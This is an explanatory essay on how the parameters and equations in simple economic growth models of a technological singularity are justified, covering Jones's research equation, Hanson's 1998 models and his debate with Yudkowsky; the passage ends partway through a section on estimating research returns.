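# Justifying parameter values and equations in simple growth models of a technological singularity

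## What does a simple growth model of a singularity consist of?

A growth model of a technological singularity is a set of equations, often only two or three. Economists and computer scientists use such models to study whether machines that do intellectual work could make technology or economic output grow far faster than it does today. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Growth models express this argument as equations in which technology raises output, some of the output or technology goes back into research, and research raises technology again.

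Whether the feedback loop runs away, stabilises or dies out depends on a few parameter values and the form of the equations. The modeller chooses both, and critics often call these choices arbitrary. Assessing that criticism requires knowing what the choices are.

### Production functions, parameters and functional forms

A simple growth model usually starts with a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In the simplest version, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L (hours of human work). *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the economic literature, sets out the standard assumptions: more of either input raises output, each extra unit of one input adds less output when the other is held fixed, and doubling both inputs doubles output.

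Many rules satisfy these assumptions. A popular one is the Cobb-Douglas function,

Y = K^a L^(1−a).

The number a is a parameter, which the modeller must set and which affects the results. Doubling capital while holding labour fixed raises output by 26 per cent if a is 1/3 and by 41 per cent if a is 1/2. The functional form is the equation without its specific numbers, in this case powers of K and L multiplied together. With this form, for any value of a between 0 and 1, output is zero when labour is zero, however many machines there are. A modeller who uses this equation to study whether robots could run an economy without people has therefore already assumed that they could not, whatever evidence about a turns up later.

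A further equation describes how capital accumulates. In the simplest case, people save a fixed fraction s of output and turn it into capital, so dK/dt = sY, where dK/dt is the yearly increase in K. The saving rate s is another parameter, and the assumption that it stays constant while other quantities change is part of the equation's form.

### Where technology comes from

With a Cobb-Douglas production function, adding machines alone cannot keep output per worker growing at a steady rate, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Technology must also improve, and growth models differ mainly in how they explain that improvement.

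In an exogenous growth model, technology improves at a rate set outside the model. The classic source is Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). If technology makes each worker 2 per cent more effective every year, and people save enough for capital to keep up, output per person eventually grows at 2 per cent a year as well. Saving more raises output per person, but it does not permanently raise the growth rate.

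Endogenous growth models bring the source of technology inside. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, described growth in this tradition as an outcome of the economic system itself, "not the result of forces that impinge from outside". Somebody in the model does research, and research produces technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the most widely used equation of this kind, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, as

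dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is now the number of researchers, and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances.

If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and a growing number produces accelerating growth. But as Trammell and Korinek point out, the number of researchers has risen dramatically while productivity growth has stayed roughly constant or declined. In 1995 Jones addressed this by making β positive, which produces what economists call semi-endogenous growth. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ A^(−β). This rate can hold steady only if the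 rising number of researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research, which happens when technology grows at the rate λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ = 1, β = 2 and n = 2 per cent, technology grows at 1 per cent a year. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model of this family in which population growth also ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research effort mainly set levels.

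### One equation and its exponent

Human populations grow slowly. If AI systems do the research, though, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people, and the semi-endogenous model changes character. Ord shows how in two lines of algebra. Let C be the quantity of computing hardware and let A measure how efficiently software uses it, so that the effective AI workforce is L = CA. Put this into Jones's equation and A turns up twice on the right-hand side:

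dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Hold the hardware constant, collect the constants into a single number k, and write r for the exponent. What is left is

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

This is the core of many singularity models. The growth exponent r is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The values used above, λ = 1 and β = 2, give r = 0, so technology grows linearly. If β is 0.5 instead, r is 1.5 and technology reaches infinity in finite time.

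Solving the equation from a starting level of A = 1 gives

A(t) = [1 + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

for every r except 1, where the solution is the ordinary exponential e^(kt). Take k = 0.1 a year, so that technology starts out growing at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent, and compare three values of r that lie close together.

| Year | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
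| 50 | 57.7 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 1,024 | about 22,026 | infinite |

After ten years the three paths are still within about 10 per cent of one another. With r = 0.9, the growth rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent by year 100. With r = 1.1, it reaches 20 per cent in year 50 and 100 per cent in year 90. In year 100 the term in square brackets, 1 − 0.01t, reaches zero. Because the solution raises this term to the power −10, A becomes infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth, which most people think of as normal, continues in the long run only if r is exactly 1. Economists call an assumption of this sort a knife-edge.

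For r above 1 and a starting level of 1, the singularity occurs in year 1/((r−1)k). Doubling k halves the wait, but for any positive k, only r determines whether a singularity occurs. The date also depends strongly on r. When k is 0.1, raising r from 1.05 to 1.2 moves the singularity from year 200 to year 50. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* works through an early model, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which spending similarly affects the date. In this model, AI joins the community of computer scientists, and the larger that community, the faster the cost of computing falls. If spending at first buys AI labour equal to the whole original community every year, the singularity comes between four and five years after machines reach roughly human ability. With a hundredth of that spending, it comes a little over 21 years after the same milestone, because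 the feedback in the equations still produces a singularity.

The modeller does not always choose r directly. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population history, which Sandberg also summarises, makes two assumptions. Each person invents at a rate proportional to existing technology, and population expands until output per person returns to subsistence. Neither assumption contains a runaway exponent, but together they make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is r = 2. Whether such an exponent is supported therefore depends on the assumptions that produced it.

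### How easily one input replaces another

Cobb-Douglas makes labour indispensable. A plain sum, Y = K + L, makes it wholly replaceable. The constant-elasticity production function covers both of these and much else:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Here a sets the weight of capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a firm maximising output from its budget will raise its ratio of capital to labour by σ per cent. When σ is zero, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, to use Trammell and Korinek's example. When σ is infinite, either input can fully replace the other. When σ is 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

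The most important thing about σ is whether it is above or below 1. Suppose a is 1/2, so that one unit each of capital and labour yields one unit of output. If capital then grows a thousandfold while labour stays fixed, output rises to about 266 when σ = 2, about 32 when σ = 1, and just under 2 when σ = 0.5. In the last case, output stays below 2 however much capital is added. The scarce input limits output when σ is below 1, but when σ is above 1 the plentiful input can substitute for the scarce one well enough that saving alone may sustain growth, with no new workers or technology. Estimates of σ for capital and labour as a whole tend to fall below 1, though it is not obvious that they apply to kinds of machine that do not yet exist.

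The same function can describe research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the discovery of ideas as a combination of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The outcome depends on σ between the tasks. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people are the "weak links", and growth does not explode unless machines take over all of them. If σ is exactly 1, a singularity can arrive once machines do a large enough fraction of the tasks. If σ is above 1, incomes become infinite in finite time under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, because human researchers are no longer necessary. Aghion and colleagues give this last result as one reason to regard σ below 1 as the natural case. This argument justifies a parameter value by its consequences, not by measuring research, so it will do little to persuade readers who find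 explosive growth less absurd than they do.

### What these models mean by "singularity"

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. A growth equation cannot express several of them, such as a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future. Others overlap a good deal, such as accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a shift to a new phase and infinite progress. In growth models, the word has three distinct mathematical senses.

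One kind of singularity is infinite output, or infinite technology, at a definite date. This is the case r = 1.1 above, which Aghion and colleagues call a "Type II" growth explosion. Hardly anybody expects it to happen literally, since it is physically impossible. Modellers who use such equations expect them to stop fitting before that date. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, which also contain infinities. Physicists treat those infinities as marking the limits of the theory and still use it elsewhere. Ord adds that such a curve could cover an enormous range of capability even if it fit for only a short time. This defence is fair, but if the equation fails somewhere before year 100, the modeller should give some account of where, and year 100 is no longer a forecast of when anything will happen.

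In a weaker sense, called a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on every date. For example, suppose machines can do all the work, so that output is Y = AK, and technology A improves by 2 per cent a year. Ignoring depreciation, output then grows at 2 per cent plus sA, where s is the saving rate. If s is 0.2 and A starts at 0.2, growth begins at 6 per cent a year, reaches 10 per cent after about 35 years and 18 per cent after about 70, and keeps rising without becoming infinite. Both types count as explosive growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Within the family dA/dt = kA^r, every explosive path also reaches infinity at a finite date, but other equations can produce explosive growth without doing so.

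In the last sense, a singularity is a jump from one steady growth rate to a much higher one. The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent, since it raised world growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows at 4.3 per cent a year until machines become cheap enough to replace workers, and at 45 per cent afterwards. The falling price of computers and the shares of output that go to equipment and labour drive this result, without any exponent above 1.

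People who speak of "the singularity" do not always say which of these they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting infinite progress in finite time, and Ray Kurzweil's date of about 2045 as referring to accelerating growth of the milder type. The difference matters for justification because evidence that r exceeds 1 would be very relevant to Vinge's claim but hardly at all to Hanson's.

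### What critics mean by "arbitrary"

Some unsupported choices are harmless. Solow opened his 1956 paper by remarking that all theory depends on assumptions "which are not quite true", and he called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend sensitively on it. He wrote that crucial assumptions ought to be reasonably realistic. In the worked example, r is crucial to whether a singularity occurs, but k is not. A complaint about a crucial choice can mean several things, and a good answer to one may not address another.

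Sometimes the critic means that the modeller gave no evidence. Kurzweil's model of accelerating returns, for example, assumes without explanation that the resources available for computation grow at a steady exponential rate, and it produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Sandberg found no reason why those resources should not grow along with knowledge, in which case the model would have a finite-time singularity. Aghion and colleagues are more open about a similar gap. In their model of the wider economy, the share of income going to capital depends on how quickly people automate new tasks, and they admit that nobody yet knows enough to write an equation for that rate. Instead, they try several paths of automation and report the results of each.

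Another complaint is that the evidence allows many values, as is usually the case for λ and β in models of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists surveys and field experiments inside the leading AI laboratories as future work needed to improve estimates of its key parameters. The uncertainty matters most near the border between one kind of growth and another. As Ord stresses, the behaviour of these feedback loops is extremely sensitive there, and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. An estimate of r between 0.9 and 1.1 would be quite good by the standards of economics, but that range covers all three columns of the table.

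Some choices are made for convenience. A power of A is, in Ord's words, a "natural and convenient" way to get slow, exponential and explosive growth from one adjustable equation, but it is only one way. Modelers may also borrow a model because it is familiar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes recent work on AI progress for this, since much of it adapts Jones's equation. Research in these models is a single quantity measured in units of efficiency, so doing the same work more efficiently and becoming able to do new work count as the same thing.

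Economists have also chosen equations to avoid certain results. Sandberg observes that the equations for the growth of knowledge in published models usually rule out explosions. He cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who in 2007 set two conditions for a plausible history of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite at any finite future date, and it must not have been zero at any finite past date. In the worked example, technology becomes infinite in year 100 if r = 1.1, and it was zero a hundred years before the start if r = 0.9. Only r = 1 satisfies both, so two reasonable-sounding conditions fix r at an exact value without any data. Sandberg objects that they require a highly abstract equation to hold for all time, when a modeller may want to use it for only a few decades. More data on r would not settle that disagreement. It would not answer the complaint about the power law either,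 because even a very precise estimate of the exponent assumes a power law.

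## How did Robin Hanson defend his models, and what did he ask of others?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wrote two papers presenting growth models of a singularity, and argued about other people's models on the Extropians list, an email discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. In his posts he was fairly definite about what a modeller should give the reader, and his own two papers are a good test of that standard.

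Hanson made his first demand in February, after Anders Sandberg proposed on the list to study whether small differences between competing groups would grow without limit. Sandberg's model would have one equation for each group, with exponential growth in the group's technology and terms for technology leaking from one group to another. Hanson applauded the attempt, but he urged everyone to start from variations on standard economic growth models instead of "just making up functional forms". He added that he still planned to learn the field better himself. His advice is practical because economists already know a good deal about how the standard equations behave, though a standard equation can still be wrong for machines that do research.

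### From Moore's law to an equation

In September the list debated Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity. In a selection of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He wanted an argument for "explosive growth", meaning sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. The closest he found was on the web pages of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI that improves itself.

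Yudkowsky started from the fact that computer speeds double about every two years when humans do the research. If computers that think as fast as people took over, their first doubling would also take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computing power would be infinite.

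Hanson checked this against history in two ways. If the thinking of all humanity drives hardware progress, computing hardware should have improved as population grew, but for a very long time it did not improve at all. If only hardware researchers count, progress should have sped up in proportion to their number over the previous fifty years. Hanson believed it had not, but he had no figures and asked readers for some. This second objection resembles the observation that led Charles Jones to make β positive in 1995.

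Yudkowsky answered that the scenario was only a minimum case, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson disagreed, arguing that the scenario might be much too optimistic in other respects and that Yudkowsky would have to answer those criticisms before anyone could treat it as a plausible lower bound. Within two weeks, Hanson offered his own lower bound.

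On 24 September Hanson tried to put a later version of Yudkowsky's argument into equations. An AI could work on its computing power, on the efficiency of its code or on its intelligence, and its success at each depended on the current level of all three. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had listed a breakthrough as one logical possibility among many without arguing that it was plausible. Yudkowsky replied that, for any reasonable function, such a process gives a curve that is either flat or sharp, because improvements either sustain further improvements or peter out. As an example he wrote that technology grows exponentially if intelligence is constant, but that if intelligence depends on technology a more realistic model is

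dA/dt = e^A,

where A is the level of technology. The solution goes to infinity at a finite date.

Both steps are weak. With a growth exponent of 0.9, as in the earlier table, technology grows without limit while its percentage growth rate falls, which is neither flat nor sharp. Yudkowsky's premise also leads to a different equation: if technology and intelligence are the same quantity, and intelligence sets the percentage growth rate, then dA/dt = A × A, which is the case r = 2. That equation also has a finite-time singularity, so his conclusion still holds, but he gave no reason for the exponential.

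Hanson answered within hours that "more realistic" was not a sufficiently detailed argument, and that even this equation did not imply fast growth, because its general form contains numbers that Yudkowsky had left out. Hanson wrote three of them, but one only rescales another, so the equation comes down to

dA/dt = a·e^(bA).

Here a is the speed of progress when A is zero, and b measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. Starting from A = 0, the solution is

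A(t) = −(1/b) ln(1 − abt),

which becomes infinite after 1/(ab) years. If a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, that is 200 years. If a = 0.1 and b = 1, it is 10 years. Yudkowsky's version sets both numbers to 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time, and nothing in his argument determines whether the unit is a year or a century. Hanson later made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's claim that sufficient intelligence could invent nanotechnology and turn the planet into a computer. The question was how fast this would happen, and a list of eventual consequences does not answer it.

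### Equally simple models without an explosion

Yudkowsky then gave up the equation. He called it just as worthless as the argument from Moore's law and said he did not think any simple equation for growth rates had real value. He said his main argument was the feedback into the system.

The next day Hanson rejected this response. He was happy to use simplified models as a means to understanding. But many systems have feedback and do not explode, and he objected that Yudkowsky had not shown why his models were better than "equally simple models without explosive growth".

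Changing one sign in Yudkowsky's equation gives a rival, dA/dt = a·e^(−bA), in which existing technology makes further progress harder instead of easier. Both versions have the same two parameters and start at the same speed. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, technology reaches 0.103 after ten years in the explosive version and 0.098 in the rival. After a century the levels are 1.39 and 0.81. In year 200 technology becomes infinite in the explosive version, while in the rival it has only just reached 1.39. The word "feedback" describes both equations, and a modeller who writes down only the first has assumed that growth will be explosive.

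Hanson's demand seems right to me, but it applies to both sides. A modeller who prefers the rival equation also has to explain why technology should hold progress back. Hanson himself wrote that systems with explosive growth are very rare in practice, but gave no evidence for this.

Hanson did offer such an explanation a few days later. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10 per cent better. As the AI improved, it could try any given idea faster. But it would sensibly begin with the easiest and most promising ideas, so later successes would take more work. Hanson thought experience in similar areas, such as computer hardware, suggested that the AI's abilities would not improve faster than the problems got harder. Yudkowsky welcomed this as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear".

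A little arithmetic shows what the model leaves open. Let the first success take a month, and let each success require h times as much work as the one before. Since the AI works 1.1 times as fast after each success, each wait is h/1.1 times the last. If h is 1.05, the waits shrink and add up to 22 months, by which time the AI has made infinitely many improvements. If h is 1.1, each success takes a month and growth is exponential. If h is 1.15, the waits lengthen, and after fifty successes the next one takes about nine months. So Hanson's model can explode too. It differs from Yudkowsky's equation in having a number whose meaning is clear, one that somebody could at least try to measure. (In Jones's notation λ is 1 here, and β is below 1 exactly when h is below 1.1.)

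Yudkowsky objected that h need not stay the same. He agreed that returns would fall along any single list of ideas, but he argued that an AI that has become more intelligent can think of a new list, and that the potential for explosive growth came from this interaction between the thinker and the lists. If the intelligence gained from one list is too small to produce another, the process stops. His account of what would have to happen is reasonable, but neither he nor Hanson gave evidence on how much intelligence a new list requires.

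### Hanson's June 1998 model

By then Hanson had published his own model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which treats all investment as one market. Technology determines how good the available investment projects are, and human nature determines what return people want before they will save. When good projects are scarce, better technology mostly raises the share of resources that people save. As that share approaches its limit, better technology instead raises the return on investment, and growth can become very fast.

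Three equations describe this. In them, R is the market rate of return, g the growth rate of consumption per person and n the growth rate of population:

R = p + a·g

R = i·T

g + n = s·T

In the first equation, people want a higher return if they discount the future more heavily (p) or expect to be richer later (a·g). The letter a now stands for risk aversion. In the second, T is the total return on an investment, and i, which Hanson calls "internality", is the fraction that the investor receives. If i is 0.5, half the benefit goes to other people, for example because they copy an invention. In the third, total growth equals the fraction of capital that people save, s, times the total return on that capital. Hanson doesn't specify the remaining relation, which is how the return on the worst project falls as people save more. His model therefore gives conditions for fast growth but not a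 date, which comes only from extrapolating a trend.

Putting the third equation into the first, and using the second, gives

T = (p − a·n)/(i − a·s) and g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s).

Growth becomes very large as s approaches i/a, where the denominators go to zero. Since s cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if i is below a. If a is 1, that means investment must on balance benefit people other than the investor. When s is below i/a, a positive return also requires p to be greater than a·n. Hanson's appendix reverses this last inequality. It also gives growth per person as s(p − n)/(i − a·s), but for a = 1 that expression actually equals g + n. With Hanson's figures for 1995, the printed formula gives 3.4 per cent and the correct one 2 per cent. His conclusions do not depend on either error.

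The numbers themselves have very different kinds of support.

| Quantity | Value | Hanson's support | Does it affect his date of about 2150? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person and of population | 2.0% and 1.4% in 1995 | Historical estimates for four dates since 1750 | Yes |
| Discount rate, p | 3% | Standard value, argued from evolution | Yes |
| Risk aversion, a | 1 | Standard value, argued from evolution | Yes |
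| Depreciation | 5% | Typical value for non-human capital | No |
| Internality, i | 50% | "Somewhat arbitrarily" chosen | No |

A critic would naturally challenge the last row. For 1995, the first equation gives a market return of 3 + 2 = 5 per cent. With i at 50 per cent, the total return is 10 per cent and people save 34 per cent. With i at 80 per cent, the total return is 6.25 per cent and they save 54 per cent. The choice of i therefore greatly affects these two columns of Hanson's table.

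He also had slightly more support for his value of i than his wording suggests. After adding depreciation, his figures imply a gross saving rate of 56 per cent. He compares this with standard values of about 20 per cent for investment in non-human capital and about a third for that capital's share of income. If the 20 per cent is a share of income and people invest in each kind of capital in proportion to its earnings, total gross saving is about 60 per cent. Setting i at 80 per cent would imply a rate of 75 per cent, which fits much worse. The check is rough because it applies the depreciation rate of machines and buildings to education as well, but it favours a value near a half.

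More importantly, i drops out of the date. Hanson extrapolates the ratio s/i, and the equations give

s/i = (g + n)/(p + a·g),

which does not contain i. For 1995 the ratio is 3.4/5, or 68 per cent. For 1825, when growth per person was 0.8 per cent and population growth 0.5 per cent, it is 34 per cent. A straight line through these two points reaches 100 per cent, where growth becomes infinite if a is 1, in about 2156. Any value of i gives the same year. What i does determine is whether fast growth is possible, since it must be below a, and how much people would have to save to get there. Values of 50 and 80 per cent both pass the first test. Hanson nevertheless wrote that "our ignorance about the internality parameter is cause for concern", and for the possibility of a singularity he was right.

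The date depends much more on the discount rate. If p is 2 per cent instead of 3, the same extrapolation gives about 2061. If p is 4 per cent, it gives about 2244. Raising a to 1.5 and leaving p at 3 per cent also gives 2061, because p and a affect the date only through their ratio, p/a.

It also depends on the straight line. Growth is almost inversely proportional to the distance between s/i and 100 per cent, so a line that crosses 100 per cent at a definite date implies a finite-time singularity before any economic reasoning is added. If the remaining gap instead shrinks by a constant percentage each year, a curve through the same two points gives growth of about 7 per cent per person in 2156, with population growth still at 1.4 per cent. Hanson's data for four dates can hardly settle whether the line or the curve is better, especially as he had data from only two countries for 1750 and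 called that growth estimate very crude.

### Preferences from evolution

Hanson cited typical values for p and a, which matter a lot in his models. He also argued that natural selection should have produced these values, which would be a reason to expect them to last while technology changes.

A child has half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child one generation later about half as much as resources now. A discount rate of 3 per cent halves the value of something in 23 years, which fits a generation of about that length. But the figure is not very precise. A generation of 30 years would imply 2.3 per cent, and Hanson's extrapolation would then give a date in the early 2090s.

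The argument for a risk aversion of a = 1 concerns risks that affect all copies of a gene at once. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to double everyone's resources or cut them by 60 per cent, an average gain of 20 per cent. One good round and one bad round multiply resources by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so a lineage that keeps accepting the gamble will almost surely shrink. Selection therefore favours those who judge such gambles by the average logarithm of the result, which is what a = 1 means.

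This argument relies on evidence about risk, but the model contains no risk. Its parameter *a* measures how much extra return people want for postponing consumption when they expect to be richer later. The usual utility functions use one number for both this preference and attitudes to risk, so evidence about risk applies to *a* only if that functional form is right. Hanson also has to assume, as he says, that future investors will have much the same preferences as the people whom evolution shaped.

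Hanson ended the paper by asking people who expect rapid growth from a particular technology to explain, in standard economic terms, why it would raise returns on even the worst investment that anyone makes. He thought this would be hard, because almost all production needs many inputs and the slowest to improve becomes a bottleneck. For example, even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for its transport, which made up most of the price.

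### A model that was meant to be conservative

On 30 September Hanson announced a second paper on the list. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds machine workers to a standard Solow model. Output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ.

A is again technology, K is other capital and M is computers. The exponents α, β and γ are the shares of output attributable to labour, other capital and computers, and this β is unrelated to the one in Jones's equation. Labour L is the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them. Nobody builds such machines until computers are cheap enough. Investors then build as many as they can employ profitably, and labour no longer depends on slow population growth.

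In steady growth, with computer prices falling at the rate c, the growth rate of output before the change is

(growth of A + α × growth of population + γc)/(1 − β − γ).

After machine intelligence arrives, the population term disappears and labour's share moves to computers, so γ becomes α + γ. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumes that population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 per cent. The formula then gives growth rates of 4.3 per cent before machine intelligence (output doubles every 16 years) and 45 per cent afterwards (every 18 months). If people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers like human waiters, and labour's share falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

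On the list, Doug Bailey questioned Hanson's choice to make technology exogenous in this model. He thought endogenous growth would better suit an economy with advanced AI, and he doubted that diminishing returns would still apply once capital consisted largely of knowledge. Hanson replied that these were the same objection, since endogenous growth models work by removing diminishing returns. He had chosen exogenous growth because endogenous models make big changes in growth easier to get, and because economists agree less on how to build them. He wanted to avoid the accusation that he had "cooked" the result.

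Bailey accepted this reason but argued that machine managers might also use all kinds of capital far more efficiently, by assessing investments faster or adjusting factories continuously. Hanson answered that a fall in the price of computation already covered this. His answer works for a single improvement, which raises output once and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. But if better management also made technology improve faster year after year, the model would miss that effect because its rates are fixed.

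J. Maxwell Legg drew the opposite lesson from the lack of agreement among economists, arguing that if there were many endogenous models, Hanson had more to try and a better selection to choose from. Hanson said that he wanted something closer to a lower bound on growth than to the most realistic model. More realistic models are more complex, which makes them harder to compare and evaluate. I think this answers Legg only in part. Someone who wants a lower bound doesn't need the most realistic model, but does need to know that the plausible alternatives give higher growth, which requires trying some of them.

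The paper does try a model in which general technology and computer prices improve with accumulated production experience. Hanson sets the strength of this learning to reproduce today's growth rate, with output doubling every 16 years. When labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. At 0.24, there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. In the exogenous model, a fall to 0.241 only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14. Leaving out the feedback from output to technology therefore makes the exogenous model far more conservative.

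### When is a lower bound conservative?

Hanson lists several assumptions that probably lead him to underestimate growth: technology does not speed up when the economy does, doubling all inputs less than doubles output, and machines create no new kinds of jobs. Underestimates like these do not establish a lower bound unless the assumptions that push growth upwards are also harmless, as Hanson had told Yudkowsky on 18 September.

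Hanson ignores depreciation and assumes that investors can build machines instantly. Adding a constant rate of depreciation or a constant construction delay would change the amount of capital and could slow the transition, but would not change the steady growth rate of 45 per cent.

Hanson reports that raising the three shares by 20 per cent, while lowering general technology growth so that the economy starts from about the same growth rate, brings the new doubling time below six months. He does not report the effect of lowering the shares. Lowering them by 20 per cent, and adjusting general technology in the same way, gives growth of about 24 per cent after the change, a doubling in almost three years. Keeping his shares but having computer prices halve every four years gives about 26 per cent. Growth still rises roughly sixfold in both cases, so the main result holds up well, but a reasonable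 person could get a figure lower than 45 per cent from these equations.

The functional form is the least conservative part of Hanson's September model. His three shares add up to 0.77, and the missing 0.23 gives diminishing returns, as if production also needed something in fixed supply, such as land. Because the model multiplies powers of its inputs together, a fixed input slows growth but never stops it. If the elasticity of substitution were below 1, a fixed input would eventually cap output. Hanson's June paper had named land, raw materials, energy and waste disposal among the possible bottlenecks, but the September model doesn't allow any of them to become one.

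Hanson calls his results "robust" because two further versions of the model give similar ones. One has many types of jobs, and the other separates hardware, software and education from other capital. In the first, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, if the human advantage varies threefold across those jobs and growth per person is 22 per cent a year. But both versions keep fixed rates of technological progress and the multiplied powers, so they test the effect of gradual automation rather than the assumptions that matter most for the bound.

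Hanson anticipated that readers might reject 45 per cent growth as absurd. He pointed to his own projection from past changes in world growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a comparable jump. That date has passed without one, though he had warned of large uncertainties. Yudkowsky called the model's outcome a "Weak Singularity" and did not think it probable. He expected machines much more intelligent than people, which the model does not include.

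### What Yudkowsky asked for in 2013

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Hanson's model leaves out the most important investments. More computing power can be used to run more, faster, larger or better-designed minds, but Hanson's model counts only the increase in number. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving factors out did not mean he thought them negligible, and that it is usually impossible to build a model that neglects nothing important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that in this case the omissions all biased the estimate downwards. The two positions are compatible if Hanson's figure is read as a lower bound rather than a forecast.

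Yudkowsky also brought back his 1998 equation, this time with a derivation. In his Moore's law argument, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The first now takes 18 months, so the whole infinite series takes 36 months. If the researchers speed up continuously instead of after each doubling, speed grows in proportion to its own square and becomes infinite after about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not ask readers to believe such figures, but he thought the calculation was suggestive, since it is hard to see why progress in chips should keep its old pace when the researchers think much faster.

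Yudkowsky describes the underlying dispute as one between two lessons about method. The "outside view", which he associates with Hanson, means forecasting from similar past cases while ignoring the details of the present one. It favours measured quantities. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that a measured relation can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. It favours looking for the causes of a trend, which for chips would include how hard the next improvement is and how fast the engineers work. Yudkowsky argues that the outside view is difficult to apply because everyone chooses different past cases. Ray Kurzweil picks Moore's law, Hanson picks the arrival of farming and industry, and someone else picks failed prophecies of a new world.

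Yudkowsky's proposal has three steps. First, people on each side should write down the growth curves they believe relate investment to results, and say which past observations rule out which curves. Next, somebody should put the positions into a common format, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which facts are hard to reconcile with each position. The last and most ambitious step is to build a family of models broad enough to contain something like the truth, give more initial weight to simple and regular curves, and update those weights on the evidence. The modeller should then alter or delete parts of the model to see how much the answers change. Yudkowsky expected this to yield a few yes-or-no answers but no precise dates.

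Hanson had asked Yudkowsky for a reason to prefer one equation to its equally simple rivals. Yudkowsky went further and wanted the rivals included in the same analysis, with the reasons for discarding each one stated explicitly. He did not carry out this project, which he called an open problem, perhaps the size of a doctoral thesis or larger. He already expected the answer to be an intelligence explosion, because he thought history ruled out most regular curves without one.

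Yudkowsky's example for chips is that a curve of rising difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also imply, falsely, that human engineers had achieved less than exponential progress. This does not follow if the number of engineers was growing. The earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 2 fits exponential progress by a growing workforce, but it has no explosion when machines take over the research. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky writes that Intel's research effort grew exponentially, but the power of its processors doubled in less time than the cost of developing them. That would put λ/β above 1, which would rule out this case and favour an explosion. He gives no figures for the two doubling times, and the comparison would overstate λ/β if research at Intel's suppliers and in universities grew faster than research at Intel.

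## What evidence can support a parameter value?

Yudkowsky's remark about Intel compares the doubling time of research effort with the doubling time of what that effort achieved. Modellers often use such comparisons to set the research returns ratio, λ/β, which determines whether Jones's equation produces runaway growth once machines do the research. The ratio is therefore a good example of how well evidence can support a parameter value. A modeller can estimate such a value statistically, calibrate it so that the model reproduces a known fact, borrow it from earlier work, as Hanson did with his discount rate, or rely on the judgement of people in the field.

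### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), technology grows steadily when the growth of research input exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research. Its growth rate, g_A, is then λ/β times g_L, the growth rate of research input L, which may be people, money or computing power. Dividing by g_L gives

λ/β = g_A/g_L.

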